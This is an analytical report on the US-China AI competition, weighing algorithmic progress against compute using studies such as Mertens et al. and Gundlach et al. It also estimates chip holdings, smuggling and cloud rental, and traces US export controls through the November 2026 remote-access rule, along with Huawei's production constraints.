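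Ho has since listed the problems with this estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Its 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The formula also wrongly treats all labs as having equally good methods at any given date, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, which suggests a lower figure of two- to fivefold a year.

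These rates give an estimate of how much extra compute a rival needs when labs keep their methods secret. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of r each year, a rival whose methods are d months old needs r^(d/12) times as much compute to keep up.

| Yearly gain from methods | 1 month late | 3 months late | 1 year late | 2 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Ho's range) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
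| 3 (the 2024 estimate) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 (Ho's best guess) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 10 | 100 |
| 50 (high end) | 1.4 | 2.7 | 50 | 2,500 |

At Ho's best guess, a three-month delay in learning new methods sets a rival back by the equivalent of a factor of 1.8 in compute, whereas many Chinese labs have about a tenth of the compute of their American competitors. At that rate, keeping all its new methods secret for a year would help a lab as much as having ten times the compute. Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy and the case for chip controls can therefore rest on the same rate of progress but different assumptions about how long a lab can keep a secret. The right-hand columns are the better guide for small improvements and private datasets, which rivals may never learn about.

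### Compute and test scores across 809 models

The most direct attempt to separate the two comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. They corrected each score for guessing and fitted this equation:

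ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, where y is the corrected score. C is the training compute, so β is the gain from using ten times as much. The term δ depends on which of three periods the model was released in, and captures progress that all developers share. The term ν varies by developer and captures what Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". The term ε captures whatever is specific to the individual model.

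They estimated β at 0.79, and δ rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last. To express the shared progress in terms of compute, they raised ten to the power of 0.69/0.79, which gives about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate.

A model that scores 70% has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With a tenth of the compute, its log-odds would fall by 0.79, to 0.06, a score of about 51%. With all its compute but only the shared methods of the first period, they would fall by 0.69, to 0.16, a score of about 54%. By this estimate, a year and a half of progress in shared methods raised the score slightly less than a tenfold increase in compute would.

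Compute matters most at the frontier because it grew by far more than tenfold. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a corrected score of 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two models, which adds 2.9 in their equation. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3, while effects specific to the two models subtract 1.3. They estimate that compute accounts for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's, which they summarize as 80 to 90%.

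This figure applies only to the top of the range. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14%, and the individual model nearly half. Below the frontier, methods have made a large difference. The smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% used one-fiftieth as much compute at the end of the period as at the start. Shared and company-specific improvements contributed about equally to that reduction.

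### Weak data on the largest models

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took their figure, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The −1.3 in their breakdown is a reason for caution, because it implies that GPT-4.5, compared with Llama 2, got about 44 times less out of its compute than the equation predicts. An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would produce the same result. If the estimate is ten times too high, the contribution of compute drops from 2.9 to 2.1 and most of the unexplained shortfall disappears.

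To deal with this, they repeated the analysis without any models from that website and again found that compute was the main driver. In this version, DeepSeek-V3 is the best model, with a corrected score of 73.2%. But they give its compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the six-operations rule gives when all 671 billion of its weights are counted. V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its actual training compute was about 18 times lower, around 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

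With the lower figure, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds in the equation. The log-odds rose by 1.8 between the two models, so most of the improvement would have to come from methods, data and whatever V3 learned from other models. This correction is rough because recounting every mixture-of-experts model would also change β, but the check meant to confirm the importance of compute seems to depend on a counting error.

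The equation may also fit large models badly. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 largest models from major developers, β fell to 0.47. At that value, a tenfold cut in compute would lower a score of 70% to 59%, while losing the shared progress would lower it to 51%. Shared progress would then be worth about 50 times the compute, rather than 7.5 times. Errors in the compute estimates push β towards zero, though, which exaggerates the role of methods, and these errors are probably worst for large models. The true value may well lie between the two results, but the headline share for compute seems to be stated too confidently.

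The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, for lack of data on the compute they use while answering. Adding them reduced the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, though compute remained the largest factor. Ho and a colleague at Epoch AI have estimated that early reasoning training improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. On those tests, a single method that OpenAI kept secret therefore gave about as much benefit as a leading American lab's whole compute advantage over a typical Chinese lab, and DeepSeek took four months to match it.

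### What the developer effect captures

Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. The table converts the study's coefficients into factors relative to small developers.

| Developer | Efficiency factor | Statistically distinct from small developers? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | No |
| Meta | 4.8 | Barely |
| Google | 6.2 | Yes |
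| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7.0 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | No |
| OpenAI | 10.5 | No |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | Yes |
| Nvidia | 61 | Yes |

Microsoft and Nvidia are unlikely to have had the best secrets in the industry, since neither led the frontier in this period. Microsoft was known for its Phi series, small models trained largely on text written by bigger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, which passed the 15% mark with the least compute of any model in the data, by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate it. The regression counts only the compute used for the small model, so much of what looks like efficiency is work that a larger model had already done. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models and good datasets among the things the developer effect may include.

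DeepSeek's factor of 2.3, by contrast, is too low because V3's compute was overstated. If the compute of all its models had been overstated as much, the corrected factor would be about 42. The right correction is smaller because some of its earlier models were dense, but it could easily move DeepSeek above OpenAI.

The estimates for the companies that matter most to the argument about secrecy are too imprecise to use. OpenAI's factor of 10.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to more than 500. The study is good evidence that developers differ, but poor evidence about whether OpenAI or Anthropic has methods that DeepSeek lacks. Even within a single company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. A company with secret methods that reliably work better should be more consistent than that, although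 some of the spread comes from models tuned for other purposes.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues asked which inventions could have produced Ho's 22,000-fold gain. They removed modern features from a small transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the features they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) raised the total to only about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

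They attribute this to two changes that become more valuable as training runs grow. One is the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, whose advantage grew about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, according to figures Epoch AI quotes from an earlier version of the paper. The other is a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that the model and the data should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones.

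Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimated gains of 352 times from the transformer, 3.7 times from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 times from everything else, which multiply to about 3,360 times. Because the gains multiply, they used logarithms to measure each one's share of the total. By that measure, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two changes whose gains depend on scale, account for 88%.

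If these estimates are right, better methods have helped rich labs much more than poor ones. The estimated gain from a decade of better methods is perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would imply, but thousands-fold for labs that could afford the largest runs.

Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017 and the Chinchilla correction in 2022. Both countries already have them, so they can't explain a present gap in knowledge between American and Chinese labs. They matter for the race mainly as a guide to the next large invention. If its value also grows with compute, a Chinese lab with less compute could read the full method on the day of publication and still fall further behind.

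The result also makes it harder to separate the contribution of methods from that of compute. Today's designs appear to become about 63% more efficient each year relative to the LSTM, even if nobody invents anything, because training runs keep growing. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of about two. Some of what Ho's 2024 paper counted as better methods may therefore be the effect of more compute.

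All of this depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The experiments stopped at a scale at least 10,000 times smaller than the one at which Gundlach and colleagues draw their conclusion, so small errors in the slopes become large errors at the larger scale. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, twice the present figure. The qualitative conclusion is more reliable than the numbers, because the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller.

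Mertens and colleagues' data provide only weak evidence that newer methods scale better. When they let the value of compute differ between periods, it rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the change was not statistically significant. All the models in their data also came out long after the transformer.

### Better data as a method

Most studies count better training data as progress in methods. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of that progress. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages and now use heavily filtered text, much of it generated by models for the tasks the developers care about. Millidge sees signs that other methods, such as DeepSeek's latent attention, the Muon optimizer and reinforcement learning, have begun to contribute more.

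*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea by combining published model designs and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scoring the trained models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from GPT-2's design to that of Ai2's OLMo 2 gave a 3.7-fold gain. Moving from the 2019 dataset, made of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to a 2025 dataset selected by a trained filter gave a 12-fold gain. Both changes together gave about a 15-fold gain, less than the 44-fold gain expected if the two multiplied, so here too the gains overlap.

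Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they doubt that the ratio holds at the frontier. Careful text selection helps a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model needs so much text that strict filtering can leave too little to train it. They also think compute savings are the wrong measure of better model designs, which have mostly made larger runs possible by keeping them from failing or becoming extremely slow.

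The finding matters for secrecy because nearly every leading lab in both countries withholds its data. If data provides most of the gain, the architectures in Chinese reports help rivals less than they appear to, and American labs protect less by withholding their architectures than by withholding their data. Labs in both countries can still filter the same public web, which limits the lead either side can gain through filtering alone.

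### How much compute it takes to invent a method

Gundlach's results suggest that a country with few chips gets less out of new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) asked whether such a country could invent new methods, and was more optimistic about its chances. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, listed 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

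Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. Google's researchers used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on the transformer, on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't require a full training run. Barnett then considered two severe limits on researchers, the compute used to train GPT-2 and eight H100 chips. About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible under either limit. Barnett concluded that US export controls are unlikely to slow the progress of methods in rival countries.

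The data don't fully support that conclusion. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each idea, so the totals leave out failed attempts and most later tests at larger scale. The list also doesn't cover closed labs or post-training. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a typical one in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek already had 2,048 somewhat weaker chips for V3, so it could run such experiments, but it couldn't run many that failed, because each would use nearly a third as much compute as V3's main training run.

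The transformer shows how Barnett and Gundlach can both be right. It took less compute to invent than most of the innovations on Barnett's list, yet Gundlach's group found that it brought the largest gains of any change they examined, most of them in runs far bigger than the original experiments. A lab with few chips could have invented it, but would have benefited less than a lab with many and might not have seen how good it was. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the reverse problem of ideas that look good in small tests and disappoint in large ones. Labs therefore need chips less for coming up with ideas than for finding out which ones are worth using.

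Chip restrictions should then do little to stop Chinese researchers from finding new methods. They should do more to limit how many methods those researchers can test at scale and how much they gain from the ones that work. DeepSeek's record fits this. The company developed both latent attention and its form of reinforcement learning through experiments on fairly small models, and both methods spread to other labs.

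### How long a shortage of compute holds a follower back

A follower with less compute also benefits from better chips and published methods, so it eventually reaches any fixed level of ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines when this closes the gap with the leader. In its model, both gain from shared improvements, but the follower's spending stays constant while the leader's grows exponentially. Starting from the same compute C₀, the follower has effective compute aᵗC₀ after t years and the leader has bᵗC₀, with b greater than a. The paper proves that if a measure of performance has a ceiling, as a test score does, the gap always eventually shrinks to zero. If the measure has no ceiling, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute, which is extremely slow.

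Suppose the leader keeps a constant tenfold lead in effective compute. Using Mertens's coefficient, if the leader scores 70%, the follower scores 51%. If both then gain a factor of 1,000 in effective compute, the leader reaches 96% and the follower 92%. The follower still makes about twice as many mistakes, even though the gap in scores has shrunk from 19 points to 4 and could be reported as nearly closed. The difference matters in long tasks, where one mistake can ruin the result. If each step of a long task has a small chance of failure, doubling that chance halves the length of task that a model can complete with the same reliability.

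Chip controls delay a restricted country for some purposes and hold it back lastingly for others. If a model only has to be good enough, for example to translate documents or to help someone carry out a known attack, the restricted country gets there later. If the advantage goes to whoever can complete the longest projects or find the most software flaws, a compute lead can last as long as the leader keeps spending more. Both claims are about the long run. Fogelson and colleagues note that even gaps that eventually close tend to widen first, and they don't predict when the gaps will start to narrow. Secret methods would slow the follower but not stop it, as long as some improvements are shared.

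### When AI systems do the research

The studies so far describe a period when people did the research, but that is changing quickly at the leading labs. According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday by mid-August. OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, twice the share in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models.

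Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same data show the forecasts were too high. At an 80% success rate, projections based on public benchmarks implied that agents could handle tasks about 33 times longer than OpenAI found in its own work. But the evaluation group METR reports that the skills that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Both can be true, since a real research project is messier than a benchmark task.

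A large increase in research labour has so far produced a much smaller increase in progress. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) cites a METR evaluation in which Anthropic's rate of progress doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, while staff informally estimated that their own productivity had increased twelvefold. If both figures are right and nothing else changed, the rate of progress rises with roughly the 0.28 power of research labour. Anthropic also gained compute during that year, so the effect of labour alone is probably smaller. This estimate is rough at best, because the public version of the evaluation omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

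O'Shei's explanation is that ideas still have to be tested on a cluster, however fast agents write the code. OpenAI similarly says that compute "may become more important over time as other bottlenecks diminish". In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week experiments on other models had taken up about 85% of the freed chips, so researchers evidently already had experiments waiting for chips.

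Automating research makes methods depend more on compute, because the agents run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can run about a tenth as many agents. With the exponent of 0.28, that lab would make progress about half as fast as the leader if it learned nothing from anyone else. The AI Futures Project's model implied an exponent of about 0.47, which would make the lab a third as fast. China's larger supply of graduates would matter less, because agents would do more of the work.

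Secrecy would also become more valuable. If methods now improve tenfold a year and the pace doubles, they would improve a hundredfold a year. A rival three months behind would then need 3.2 times as much compute to match the leader, instead of 1.8 times.

Some researchers expect a much stronger effect, in which better agents find better methods, which produce still better agents. This feedback accelerates if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of the methods, and fades if it less than doubles it. Epoch AI reports that estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Ho now considers runaway progress less likely than before, because methods that need scale to work would force labs to keep adding compute, and gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a single year. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project fear that if runaway progress did happen, an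 initial lead of a few months could become decisive.

Automating research could help the labs with fewer chips. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher cited by Patel and Han, has observed that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by training small models on different datasets and comparing the results. Such tests need little compute, and Chinese labs can run them with open models that trail the best by months. Automation will spread future gains widely if most of them come from work like this, but it will favour whoever has the most chips if they come from changes whose benefits appear only in very large runs. The public experiments are too small to show which is more likely, because Gundlach's and Patel and Han's runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of what DeepSeek used for V3.

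## How many chips China has, and what limits the supply

The United States has far more computing power than China, and compute can decide the race only if such a gap exists. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners of AI chips together had about eight times as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined, though the ratio could be anywhere from five to ten. Chinese labs narrow the gap by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, and in November 2026 the US government moved to stop this.

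### The gap between the countries

Analysts convert every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. This leaves out memory, networking and software, so it probably makes Chinese chips look better than they perform in practice.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million worldwide and a little more than 1 million in Chinese hands. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

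The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding these brings China's total to between 1.4 and 2.7 million, with a middle estimate of about 1.8 million. The five American companies had about 14 million, which is roughly five to ten times as many, with a middle estimate of eight. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one.

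None of these totals includes the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes an estimate of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents that includes Western cloud services. A second analyst, who had not seen that figure, worked backwards from the amount of AI work Chinese companies do and got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the second analyst admits to a lot of guessing and says the errors may have cancelled out.

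### The gap between the labs

A lab can't use all of its country's chips, so who trains the best model depends more on each company's compute than on the national total. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of the compute each leading American lab was using in December 2025, on owned or rented chips.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
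| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about as much computing power as all Chinese companies owned, including smuggled chips. To match OpenAI, the Chinese government would have had to give one lab nearly every AI chip in the country. Two years earlier, OpenAI had only about 103,000 H100-equivalents.

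There are no comparable estimates for Chinese labs, but some of them publish financial accounts. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu are two of the smaller Chinese developers, so the comparison overstates the gap with Alibaba or ByteDance. But OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly as much as Alibaba planned to invest in AI over three years.

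### Where Chinese labs get their compute

Chinese companies have bought Nvidia chips legally whenever American rules allowed it, and have kept using them after the rules changed. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on H800s, which Nvidia could not sell to China after late 2023. Stockpiled chips lose value quickly, because a current Nvidia B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s.

Indictments and news investigations provide evidence that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't show what was in the servers.

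Rented compute is the hardest to measure, because cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* can only narrow it to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure assumes that Chinese companies could be renting a large part of what American labs don't use, and if correct, it would make the national totals above almost meaningless. A South China Morning Post forecast, relayed by ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), is closer to the low end, at about 1 million in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that forecast was right, Chinese companies were renting about as much foreign compute in 2026 as they legally owned at home in 2025.

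Moonshot may have used both smuggled and rented chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the company had bought servers containing Nvidia's GB300 and had used more of these chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which American companies may not sell to Chinese firms. Kratsios published no evidence, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. If the claim is true, Kimi K3 shows how good Chinese engineers are with American chips, but we can infer little from it about how they would manage without them.

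### Export rules from 2022 to early 2026

The first US controls, in October 2022, covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with each other. They did not cover the H800 because its links were slower. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped considering link speed, which ended H800 sales. BIS also blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries so that factories abroad would need a licence to make chips for them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*).

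Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company operates. BIS repeated this rule in guidance on May 31, 2026, after officials began examining whether Chinese firms had been receiving chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. The following month, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

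American policy on individual chips changed direction several times in 2025. In April the government required a licence to export the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had made for China, and that summer it agreed to let sales resume. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much faster chip with about the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory.

BIS put the H200 decision into a rule on January 15, 2026. Officials now consider each application separately instead of normally refusing it. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the terms include a 25% tariff, independent laboratory tests and a cap on shipments at 50% of the volume American customers buy. Applicants must certify that the sales won't reduce the supply of chips to US customers, though the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that BIS gave no method for determining this.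 The Federal Register text also requires a list of remote users based in China.

The Chinese government also limits the supply of chips. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes Moonshot as having evaded Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips to protect the market for domestic ones, so chips may not reach China even when the US allows their export.

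The effect of these decisions depends mostly on whether they cover Nvidia's newest chips. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2025), Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four.

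### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese lab that couldn't import an Nvidia chip could often rent the same chip in Malaysia. On November 19, a new rule took effect that BIS (2026) presents as a way to treat remote access more like physical shipment.

The rule applies to chips rather than rental contracts. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s.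 DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have been nearly three times the limit.

Data centers that work together as one system count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. A Chinese lab could still rent several hundred chips in each of many separate places. Those chips would be enough to serve customers or run small experiments, but they would be poorly suited to training a frontier model, which requires chips to exchange data constantly.

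The rule also adds licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. Future restrictions are less of a threat to operators that already have all the chips they want.

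The market began to react within days. The Business Times reported that the price of renting a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and November 24, to $7.19 an hour, and that Asian data centers were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The timing fits a loss of Chinese demand, though a price change over one month could have other causes.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or longer, if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in the same report. K3 was 4.4 months behind the American frontier when it came out. If each new model had the same lag at release, Moonshot would be about seven months behind on average with a release every six months. With a release every 12 months, it would be about ten months behind on average, and more than 16 just before each release. Smaller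 updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce these figures. The sources are anonymous and Moonshot has an interest in how governments and investors see the rule, but losing the chips used for its largest experiments could plausibly double the time between releases.

Congress may go further. In January the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would close the same gap by statute. The Institute for Progress describes the AI OVERWATCH Act and the earlier GAIN AI Act as part of a bipartisan effort to put American chip buyers first. The Washington Sun reported in December that lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill but wanted Trump's approval first. An act would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule, which matters because the rules have changed about once a year or more for four years.

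### What holds back Huawei

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, partly because Nvidia's official exports had paused. Worldwide, Huawei is still far behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has half the speed of Nvidia's H100 and about a seventh of the speed of its B300. Together, the gaps in volume and speed give Nvidia roughly 25 times Huawei's total output of computing power.

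Other analysts are more pessimistic about Huawei. The Hudson Institute's David Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or about 1 to 2% of the American total. Somala and Bye's figures work out at about 210,000. Huawei is 25 times behind in their comparison and closer to 100 times behind in Feith's, partly because they compare it with Nvidia and he compares it with all American production.

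#### Manufacturing tools and yield

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's chips. Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced factories do this with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China can't buy. SMIC's older machines use longer wavelengths of light, so it has to expose each layer several times to print equally fine lines.

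SemiAnalysis took apart a recent Huawei phone chip made this way and found that SMIC's newest process packed transistors about as densely as N6, an older process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. SMIC needed more printing steps to reach that density, and its process was less mature and more expensive. Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese-made replacements for the advanced machines until after 2030.

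Huawei can make up for lower density with bigger chips, but bigger chips are more likely to have defects. In a simple model, the share of working chips is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of chips with an area of 4 square centimetres would work, but only 20% of chips twice as large. Each wafer also holds half as many of the larger chips, so doubling the area cuts the number of working chips by more than three-quarters. Designers avoid some of this loss by joining smaller pieces of silicon in one package, as Huawei does, but that adds cost and more chances for error.

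#### Memory

The supply of wafers for processors may not be what limits China's AI chip production most. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated in 2025 that even making millions of Ascend processors a month would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. It expected SMIC to be able to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, though some of those are needed for phone chips.

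Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it that supply data very quickly. When a model generates text, the chip must read the active weights from memory for every new token, so a fast processor with slow memory sits idle much of the time. According to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*, Huawei was relying on stockpiled memory in 2025, and SemiAnalysis identified memory as the main constraint. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow, but not by enough to close the gap in the number of chips.

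#### Larger systems and the use of Ascend chips

Huawei also tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Nvidia links 72 chips at full speed in one rack, while Huawei plans systems of 8,192. Full-speed links between so many chips aren't practical, so Huawei gives nearby chips faster connections than distant ones. RAND estimated in 2025 that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's earlier 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and that this would take more electricity and harder engineering. China has plenty of electricity, so the engineering is probably the greater problem.

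Satellite images give an independent check on Huawei's progress. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used the rooftop cooling equipment at a campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power the computers inside can use. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the campus had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as many H100-equivalents.

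Researchers have used Ascend chips to further train DeepSeek's V4 models, but Chinese labs still prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that six leading developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic chips. A lab whose model runs on Chinese hardware therefore has a fallback, but it might not have been able to develop the model on that hardware as cheaply or as quickly.

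### What a lab does with its chips

Even Horinger has enough chips to train a leading Chinese model. The main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP by the six-operations rule. If Horinger's chips ran as efficiently as the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3, they could finish that run in about four days. Huawei's clusters are probably less efficient, but even several weeks would be manageable. This fits Heim's argument that a country short of chips can still make one good model. The shortage limits the work around the final run more than the run itself.

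Most research compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, excluding its video models, spent about 12% of its 2025 research compute on the final training of models it released, with a 90% range of 6 to 24%. OpenAI's share is similar. Since OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, final training runs may take only about 6% of its total compute. A lab with a tenth of the chips can still do the final run by using less compute for everything else, but it will test fewer ideas beforehand and have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

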